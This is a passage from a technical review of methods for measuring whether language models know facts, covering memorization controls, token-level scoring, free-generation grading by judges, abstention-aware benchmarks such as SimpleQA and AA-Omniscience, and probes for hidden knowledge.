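where $f_S$ is a model trained on the subset $S$ of the data and $M$ is its performance on $x$. Their $M$ is teacher-forced token accuracy, averaged over all the tokens of a document. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models on random quarters of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of 300.

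These models show how high the score can be without memorization. On documents outside the training data, average token accuracy was 27.9% for web pages, 31.1% for news and 49.6% for Wikipedia. Training documents scored between 16 and 17 points higher in each dataset. So models that had never seen a Wikipedia article achieved most of the accuracy of models trained on it.

This control corrects for completions, frequent answers and name cues together, since a model trained without the text can still use them. But it measures the effect of one document, and a well-known fact appears in many. Removing one article about Paris does not lower the probability the model gives to Paris being the capital of France. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues intended this, because they were looking for rare details rather than common knowledge. To test a fact, one would have to remove every text that states or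 implies it and retrain the model.

In knowledge editing, the model before the edit is an easy control. In Xiaojie Gu and colleagues' results on ZsRE, RLEdit scored 48 points higher than the unedited model under teacher forcing, but only 25 points higher when a judge graded answers the models wrote themselves. Subtracting the unedited model's score removes what the model could already predict, but the difference still counts in full any gains from learning the form of the answers and from edits that work only after the exact prompt.

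#### A cheaper substitute for retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining by dividing the probability of a continuation after its real context by its average probability after 5,000 random contexts from the training data. To test this ratio, they retrained a small GPT-2 without each of 50 passages ending in a name. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, which supports using the ratio for ranking but not as an exact replacement for retraining.

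With the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, 55 to 90% of the sequences that counted as memorized under earlier criteria failed this test. The share depends on the threshold for the ratio, which was set at the average ratio for sequences known to be easy to predict. Estimates for rare answers are also noisy. If an answer is very likely after one context in 20,000 and has negligible probability after the rest, 5,000 samples will often be too few for a useful estimate.

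#### Invented people and the no-knowledge baseline

When the facts are invented, researchers don't need to train the control, because they can work out its best possible performance from how they made the data. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) introduced biographies of 100,000 invented people, with most details drawn at random and independently of one another, so a person's name doesn't help predict their birthplace.

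Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted this design in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Each person in their dataset has a birthplace drawn from 800 cities, a university drawn from 200, and four other attributes. A model that knows these lists but nothing about individuals can do no better than spread its probability evenly, so its loss on a birthplace is at least $\ln 800 \approx 6.7$. They call the average of this minimum loss over the six attributes the no-knowledge baseline. To make the comparison with a model's loss valid, they sum that loss over each attribute's tokens instead of averaging it.

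They score accuracy strictly, counting an attribute as correct only if every token is right, so a model that misses only the first token gets 0. They explain that this separates recall from completion. The models first learned the lists, then stayed at the baseline for a long time before learning about individuals. During that stage strict accuracy was near zero, but an average over tokens would have given credit for completing names such as "Erasmus university, Rotterdam".

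A model can also fall below the baseline. Once the models had learned about some people, they made confident wrong predictions about people they had never seen, and did worse than they would have by spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Real facts have no such exact baseline, because nobody knows how well an ideal guesser could do from names, professions and dates.

### Scoring only the token that carries the fact

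If nearly all the gain falls on one decisive token, a test could score that token and ignore the rest. The first token is the easy choice, but it fails on "University of Cambridge" because a model could predict "University" without knowing which university is correct. (Liu and colleagues use "decisive token" differently, for the last token of the subject's name in the question, where editing methods intervene.)

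Researchers can choose as the decisive token the one whose probability rises most compared with a control question about another subject. This works only if the model knows the fact, because otherwise all the gains are close to zero and the largest is due to chance. They can instead choose the token with the lowest probability after the control question. This method does not depend on the model knowing the fact, but it can select a rare spelling instead of the decisive token. When there is a known wrong answer, such as the old answer in an edit, the best choice is often the first token of the correct answer that differs from the wrong one. This is "Cambridge" when "University of Cambridge" is compared with "University of Oxford", and "Massachusetts" when "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" is compared with "Illinois Institute of Technology". Researchers should use the same token for all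 the models they compare, because otherwise a weak model may be tested on an easier one.

A softer version keeps every token but weights it by how surprising it is after the control question:

$$A_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, a_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = -\log p(y_t \mid q', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

When the weights are computed from the probabilities for the other academic, "Massachusetts" gets 97% of the weight. A model that gets only that token wrong scores 0.03 instead of 0.75. The same weighting works for answers with two informative tokens, such as "University of California, Los Angeles".

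In longer texts, even the decisive token may become easier to predict without the model knowing the fact. In *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss on passages full of new facts before any editing. The loss fell towards the end of the passages, although the later facts were just as new to the model. It still fell when they shuffled the sentences, so the later sentences were not just easier in themselves.

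The loss covered every token, so part of its fall may come from repeated names and a familiar style. Earlier sentences can also narrow down a later fact, as when a passage describes someone as Italian before giving their birthplace. Wu and colleagues made such clues less reliable during editing by randomly shifting the position information attached to the preceding text, which generally raised the initial loss. For testing, asking about each fact separately is simpler.

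### Which guesses survive the subtraction

The earlier example of Astrid Lindgren shows why the control matters so much. Suppose a model does not know where she was born, but gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.60 because of her name. Again with made-up numbers:

| Control | Probability of "Sweden" | Gain | What the control cancels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Answer:" | 0.0005 | 10.2 bits | Stock phrases, common tokens |
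| "Where was she born?" | 0.01 | 5.9 bits | Also answers common for the relation |
| Same question about random people | 0.02 | 4.9 bits | Much the same, in a more natural question |
| Same question about an invented person with a Swedish name | 0.55 | 0.1 bits | Also name cues |

Only the last control corrects for guessing from the name. The others remove the name along with other information, so a correct guess based on it counts as knowledge. The same can happen with KaRR. If "Sweden" also has an average probability of 0.02 after sentences about Lindgren that express other relations, both ratios are 30 and the guess counts as a known fact. KaRR's relation ratio does help correct for words that often occur near the subject. For example, "France" is likely after many statements about Paris, which lowers its relation ratio.

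Using a control with a closely matched name can make knowledge hard to detect. If the model did know Lindgren's birthplace and gave "Sweden" a probability of 0.95, the gain over the invented person would be only 0.8 bits. We therefore cannot tell from a small gain whether the model is guessing or knows something it could also have guessed. Averages over many people can distinguish the two cases, as long as they include some people whose birthplace does not fit their name.

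None of these corrections shows that the model would write the answer. A gain measures how much the question raised the answer's probability, which can still be low. If a question raises that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the gain is 6.6 bits, but greedy decoding will almost certainly produce something else. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also set a minimum probability, which is 0.01 for a four-token name. Even at that minimum, sampling from the model would produce the name only about once in a hundred attempts.

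## Testing what the model writes by itself

To find out what a model would answer, researchers must let it write its own response. A free-generation test gives the model the question but no part of the reference answer, so neither that answer's tokens nor its length can leak to it. But the researchers have to choose a prompt, a method for picking tokens, a stopping rule and a grader, and each choice can change the score.

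### From the prompt to the end of the answer

The prompt may contain only a question, such as "Where does Watts Humphrey work?", or it may add instructions. Most tests ask for a short answer, because a chat model given only the question may write a paragraph about Humphrey's career, which is harder to grade than an employer's name.

Instructions also affect how often a model guesses. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) told Llama and Mistral models to output "None" if they could not answer, but to try their best. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told models to answer only if they were confident, because a wrong answer was worse than none. A model that is 40% sure of "Harvard University" should write it under the first instruction and decline under the second. One prompt may not suit every model. Gekhman and colleagues had to write a different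 one for Gemma, and they note that a more carefully designed instruction might have raised the scores a good deal.

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, and a tiny lead can decide it. If "Harvard" has a probability of 0.41 and "Massachusetts" 0.40, the model writes "Harvard" every time, and the test can't distinguish this near miss from complete ignorance. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, so repeated answers show how often the model gets the fact right. But researchers then need a rule for turning several answers into one verdict. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it passes with eight attempts depends heavily on the rule:

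| $p$ | At least one right | More than half right | All eight right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.0004 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Counting a question as correct when any one of many sampled answers is right rewards guessing. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models. On average, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions and the most common sampled answer on 22.0%, but at least one sample was right on 44.3%. They suggest that some of these extra successes are guesses.

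Requiring a model to be right on every attempt suits tests of reliability. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%. This rule is too strict for a test of knowledge, because one wrong answer in many attempts is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

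The test also needs a rule for where the answer ends. Stopping at the first full stop would cut "St. Louis" down to "St" and "J. K. Rowling" to "J". A limit on the number of tokens avoids this, but a low limit may cut off a model that starts with Humphrey's career before giving the answer. A high limit allows the repetition and contradictions that lowered edited models' scores so much in WILD.

### Exact match, string search and judges

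Suppose the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the dataset lists no other names for it. Here is how three kinds of grader would treat some possible outputs:

| Output | Exact match | String search | Careful judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | right | right | right |
| MIT | wrong | wrong | right |
| He works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | wrong | right | right |
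| Harvard, after leaving the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | wrong | right | wrong |

Exact match rejects many correct answers, though it almost never accepts a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with a judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which followed a short list of steps written for each type of question. They estimated from a human check that exact match accepted 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. The judge accepted all of them, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct.

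Both results need some caution. The researchers seem to have counted every distinct wording among the 1,000 samples. Only one wording per question can match the reference exactly, so exact match would probably do better on ordinary greedy answers. The evidence that the judge missed no correct answers is also weak. For questions about spouses, people checked 135 of the roughly 311,000 answers that the judge had rejected and found no errors. If the judge had wrongly rejected 1% of the 311,000, it would have missed about 3,100 correct answers, nearly as many as the 3,400 it found, and a sample of 135 would still contain no errors about a quarter of the time.

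String search accepts an answer if the reference appears anywhere in the output, so it can mark an answer right by accident. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an edited model that had to continue "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", where the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament and then said that he was born in Rome, and the search marked the answer right because of the birthplace. In another example, the model correctly began with "Lithium", but the case-sensitive search matched only a later "lithium".

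Pohl and colleagues had people rate 200 answers of up to 64 tokens. The search rarely rejected a correct answer once the output had at least 10 tokens, but it accepted more and more wrong ones beyond about 30 tokens. These errors can affect comparisons between editors. An editor that looked up relevant facts and added them to the prompt gained more from longer outputs than one that added all the new facts. The human ratings suggest that much of this advantage came from accidental matches.

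They also compared string search with two judges, using the first 24 tokens of GPT-J's answers. The table shows how often each agreed with the human ratings:

| Dataset | String search | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-32B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZsRE | 88.2% | 62.5% | 90.3% |
| CounterFact | 91.7% | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| MQuAKE | 89.7% | 65.4% | 89.7% |
| RippleEdits | 89.6% | 75.7% | 90.3% |

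The small judge was much worse than a plain string search, and the larger one was only slightly better. But the comparison may make string search look better than it is. Three-quarters of the answers came from questions where some editor's output first matched after token 32, and the comparison stopped at 24 tokens, so it left out those late matches.

On RippleEdits, whether editing seems to help depends on the measure. Pohl and colleagues tested four editors on GPT-J, and all four scored higher than the unedited model on token accuracy (0.502 to 0.626, against 0.353) but lower with string search (0.475 to 0.537, against 0.543). Accidental matches may have raised the unedited model's string-search score, but the edits may also have damaged answers that it had right.

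#### How often judges err

Newer judges make fewer mistakes on short factual answers, though researchers often measure agreement between judges instead of accuracy. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade 98.2% of the time. Both could still make the same mistake, for instance when the reference answer is wrong.

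To find answers that a judge grades inconsistently, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had it grade each answer ten times with high randomness, then read those whose grades varied most. Some answers were correct but added information or corrected an assumption in the question. Others gave approximate numbers, such as 180 where the reference was 200, or said that the information was hard to find. For numbers, the researchers added an acceptable range to the reference answer. The judge had rejected 8,333 as the number of UN volunteers because the reference was 8,282, but accepted it once the reference allowed 8,199 to 8,365.

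They also told the judge to consider only the part that directly answers the question and to ignore anything else that doesn't contradict it. By this rule, the edited model that kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" should pass. Yang and colleagues told their judge to reject such repetition, so part of an apparent difference between models can come from the judges' instructions.

No grader can make up for a bad reference answer. At one stage of cleaning an older dataset, Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 questions and dropped 145 (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. Such flaws also affect teacher-forced scores.

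Even a small error rate can distort a low score. If a share $r$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the measured score is

$$m = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a model that is right half the time scores 0.50, but one that is right 5% of the time scores 0.095. Researchers can correct the score with $r = (m-f)/(s-f)$ if they have estimated $s$ and $f$ by checking a sample of answers.

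### Guesses that remain

Free generation prevents the correct answer from leaking to the model, but the model can still guess from cues in the question. If it guesses "Sweden" from Astrid Lindgren's name, even a perfect grader gives it full credit. Researchers can catch some of these guesses by changing the question and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

Rewording the question shows whether a correct answer depends on the wording of one prompt. In Yang and colleagues' WILD tests, paraphrasing the prompts cut average success on CounterFact from 55.7% to 28.3%, but on ZsRE only from 43.8% to 40.0%. Distraction may explain part of the larger drop, because CounterFact paraphrases can start with an unrelated sentence. For example, one puts a sentence about an army camp near Asahan before "Leonardo Balada worked in".

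Wording seems to matter less for facts that models learned in ordinary training. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models about the same facts in two phrasings, one close to the source text and one more natural. They found no significant difference in any of their 104 statistical comparisons. They compared whole distributions of scores, so a model's answer about a particular fact may still change with the phrasing. Paraphrasing also can't reveal whether a model guessed the answer from a name, because the name stays in the question.

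Repeated sampling exposes low-confidence guesses. If the model hasn't learned where someone was born, its answers will probably vary among several cities, while a birthplace it has learned should keep appearing. But a confident guess will appear just as consistently, so PRISM has separate checks for confidence and for cues in names.

#### Questions that need the fact as a step

A stronger test uses a question that the model can answer only by using the fact. Pohl and colleagues illustrate MQuAKE with an edit that changes the British prime minister from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer. The edited model should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is. As with the Steve Jobs edit, a model that only learned to write the new name fails. RippleEdits tests other inferences that follow from an edit.

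Success on such questions is better evidence than a correct one-step answer, but a model can still be right by luck. For example, if it is asked which country the author of a book comes from, it can pick the wrong author and still name the right country, because many authors come from the same country.

Failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has the edited fact with probability 0.9, has the other fact it needs with probability 0.8, and combines them successfully with probability 0.7. If these are independent, it gets only about half of the questions right. Researchers can partly separate the causes by also testing the other fact on its own, such as who Keir Starmer is married to, and leaving out the questions where the model gets that fact wrong.

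The scoring method still matters with harder questions. On MQuAKE, editing GPT-J with MEMIT raised token accuracy only from 0.204 to 0.211, but it tripled the score from string search on the generated text, from 0.050 to 0.153.

### Letting the model say "I don't know"

Most accuracy scores give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. Some newer benchmarks count the two separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA included 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates and doubtful questions and kept 1,000 of the harder ones as SimpleQA Verified.

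The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. With $C$ correct answers, $A$ attempts and $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

An extra guess adds 1 to $A$ and raises the expected value of $C$ by the guess's chance of being right. It therefore raises the expected F1 whenever that chance is above $C/(N+A)$, which is half the current F1. For example, a model with an F1 of 56% raises its expected F1 with any guess that is more than 28% likely to be right.

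A stricter score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It can reverse a ranking, as these results from 2025 show. The last column, in points out of 100, follows from the published shares:

| Model | Correct | Attempted | Correct when attempted | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 7.2 |
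| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 97.0% | 35.5% | 34.9% | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% | 28.3% | 2.9 |

GPT-4o scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on accuracy and F1 but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. It is unclear which model knows more, because Claude Opus 4 may have declined questions it could have answered.

#### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues used subtraction for the main score of AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist facts from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ unanswered questions, the index is

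$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

"Partly correct" is for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but it answered 81% of the other questions incorrectly, so its index was about −10.

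Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025. The two figures imply that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, so it guessed wrongly on more than half of the 21% that it did not get right.

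Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. A model that small is unlikely to store many specialist facts, so its low rate probably just comes from learning to decline. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability, with accuracy weighted twice as heavily. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would still get a third of the credit available for these two measures.

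Penalties discourage guessing only when the model is unsure enough. If a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. AA-Omniscience uses $\lambda = 1$, so the threshold is 50%. A model that is 60% sure of "Sweden" because of Lindgren's name should still answer unless the penalty is above 1.5. These scores measure how well a model judges its chance of being right, whether that chance comes from knowledge or from a good cue.

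### Facts a model holds but doesn't write

Free generation can also understate what a model has learned. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise it, and something similar may happen in a language model. If so, a low score in free generation doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, and a test that supplies the answer might detect it.

Gekhman and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, where guessing is hard and there is usually one clear answer. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, had the judge grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They then measured how well a scoring method $S$ ranks right answers above wrong ones:

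$$K = \frac{\text{number of right–wrong pairs in which } S \text{ ranks the right answer higher}}{\text{number of right–wrong pairs}}$$

This matches the looser definition of knowledge as ranking. The researchers calculated $K$ with three methods that use only the model's output probabilities. Two used the probability of the answer, with and without a correction for length. The third showed the model an answer and measured the probability that the model would call it true. The researchers compared these methods with a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

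The probe ranked answers best for every model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also required that no sample give the correct answer in other words, the figure was 7.2%.

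The paper's printed example is less convincing. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, apparently because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" highest. But the question contains the word "Volvo", so a preference for answers that repeat it would produce the same ranking without any knowledge of the bus.

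Hidden knowledge is a good reason to doubt that free generation finds everything a model has learned, but it gives little support to teacher-forced token accuracy. The probability of an answer comes from the same forward pass as token accuracy, and it ranked answers worse than the probe did. When the model never wrote the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, that answer usually had a very low probability too, so any credit from token accuracy would mostly be for easy later tokens. Asking the model whether a proposed answer is true worked better than either kind of answer probability.

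#### Recall failures in newer models

Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models without looking at their internal states. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each fact, and sampled eight answers to every question. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

A fact counts as encoded if the model can produce it in a setting close to the one in which it probably learned it. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence or answer a question correctly; either is enough. To count as knowing the fact, the model has to answer four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask for the answer, and two give the answer and ask for the subject.

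GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of all facts. Letting the models reason before answering cut recall failures to 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had not recalled directly, but at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read pages.

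The pass rules probably exaggerate the gap. Suppose a model passes each question with probability 0.9, with or without the passage, and its errors are independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding tasks for 99% of the facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66%. That gap is as large as the reported one, even though the passage made no difference. Errors on the same fact probably tend to occur together, so the rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

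The passage may also contain clues to the facts being tested. Calderon and colleagues had a language model select facts that are hard to guess from the passage, but 100 words about a person can narrow down a birthplace or an employer. The model may therefore have guessed some of the facts that count as encoded. Teacher forcing has a similar problem in longer texts, where earlier sentences make later facts easier to predict.

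### A protocol for one fact

No single test handles both guesses and recall failures, but a few cheap tests together can separate many of the cases. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that Watts Humphrey works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology:

1. **Ask the question.** Sample eight answers to "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" Ask for only the employer's name, allow "I don't know", and let the model stop by itself. Have a judge grade the answers, with "MIT" listed as another correct name.
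2. **Reword it.** Do the same with "Who is Watts Humphrey's employer?"
3. **Swap the subject.** Ask the original question about several academics who work elsewhere, and count how often the model answers MIT.
4. **Score the reference answer under teacher forcing.** Use the same instructions as in step 1. Record the token accuracy, then compare the probability of "Massachusetts" after the Humphrey question with its probability after the swapped questions.

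A reasonable pass mark is for more than half of the generated answers to be right. The results in the table are made up, again with one token per word. The swapped-subject column shows how many answers out of eight are typically MIT for each of the other academics.

| Humphrey, right of 8 | Reworded, right of 8 | Swapped subject, MIT of 8 | Token accuracy | Gain at "Massachusetts" | Likely explanation |
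| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.6 bits | The model knows the fact |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1 bits | It doesn't know the fact but can complete the name |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.0 bits | MIT is its usual answer for academics |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.6 bits | The answer depends on the wording of the question |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 bits | It knows the fact but writes "MIT" |
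| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.3 bits | It has learned something but rarely writes the answer |

Token accuracy is 0.75 in three of these rows and 1.00 in the other three, so telling the cases apart requires the generated answers and the controls.

The model could still produce a result like the top row by guessing from Humphrey's name. That is unlikely for an employer, but for a birthplace or native language, the researcher should also ask about an invented person with a similar name. After an edit, it also helps to ask a question whose answer depends on the new fact, such as which city Humphrey works in. If the model answers "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to that question too, the edit has probably tied the phrase to his name.

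The bottom row is the hardest to interpret. A gain of 3.3 bits could mean that the probability of "Massachusetts" rose from 0.01 to 0.10. The model may have partly learned the fact, or it may only weakly associate Humphrey with the state. The researcher could let the model reason before answering, or ask it whether Humphrey works at MIT and then ask the same about the other academics. Recall failure becomes more plausible if the model answers yes only for Humphrey, but a yes for everyone would be uninformative.

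Neither "I don't know" nor "Harvard University" counts as a right answer, but the researcher should record them separately. Eight answers of "Harvard University" suggest a definite false belief, or an old fact that survived an edit, whereas eight refusals may only mean that the model is cautious. After refusals, the question is worth repeating with an instruction to give a best guess. The researcher should also take more samples when the count is close to the pass mark, because a model that is right half the time gets more than four out of eight in only 36% of tests.
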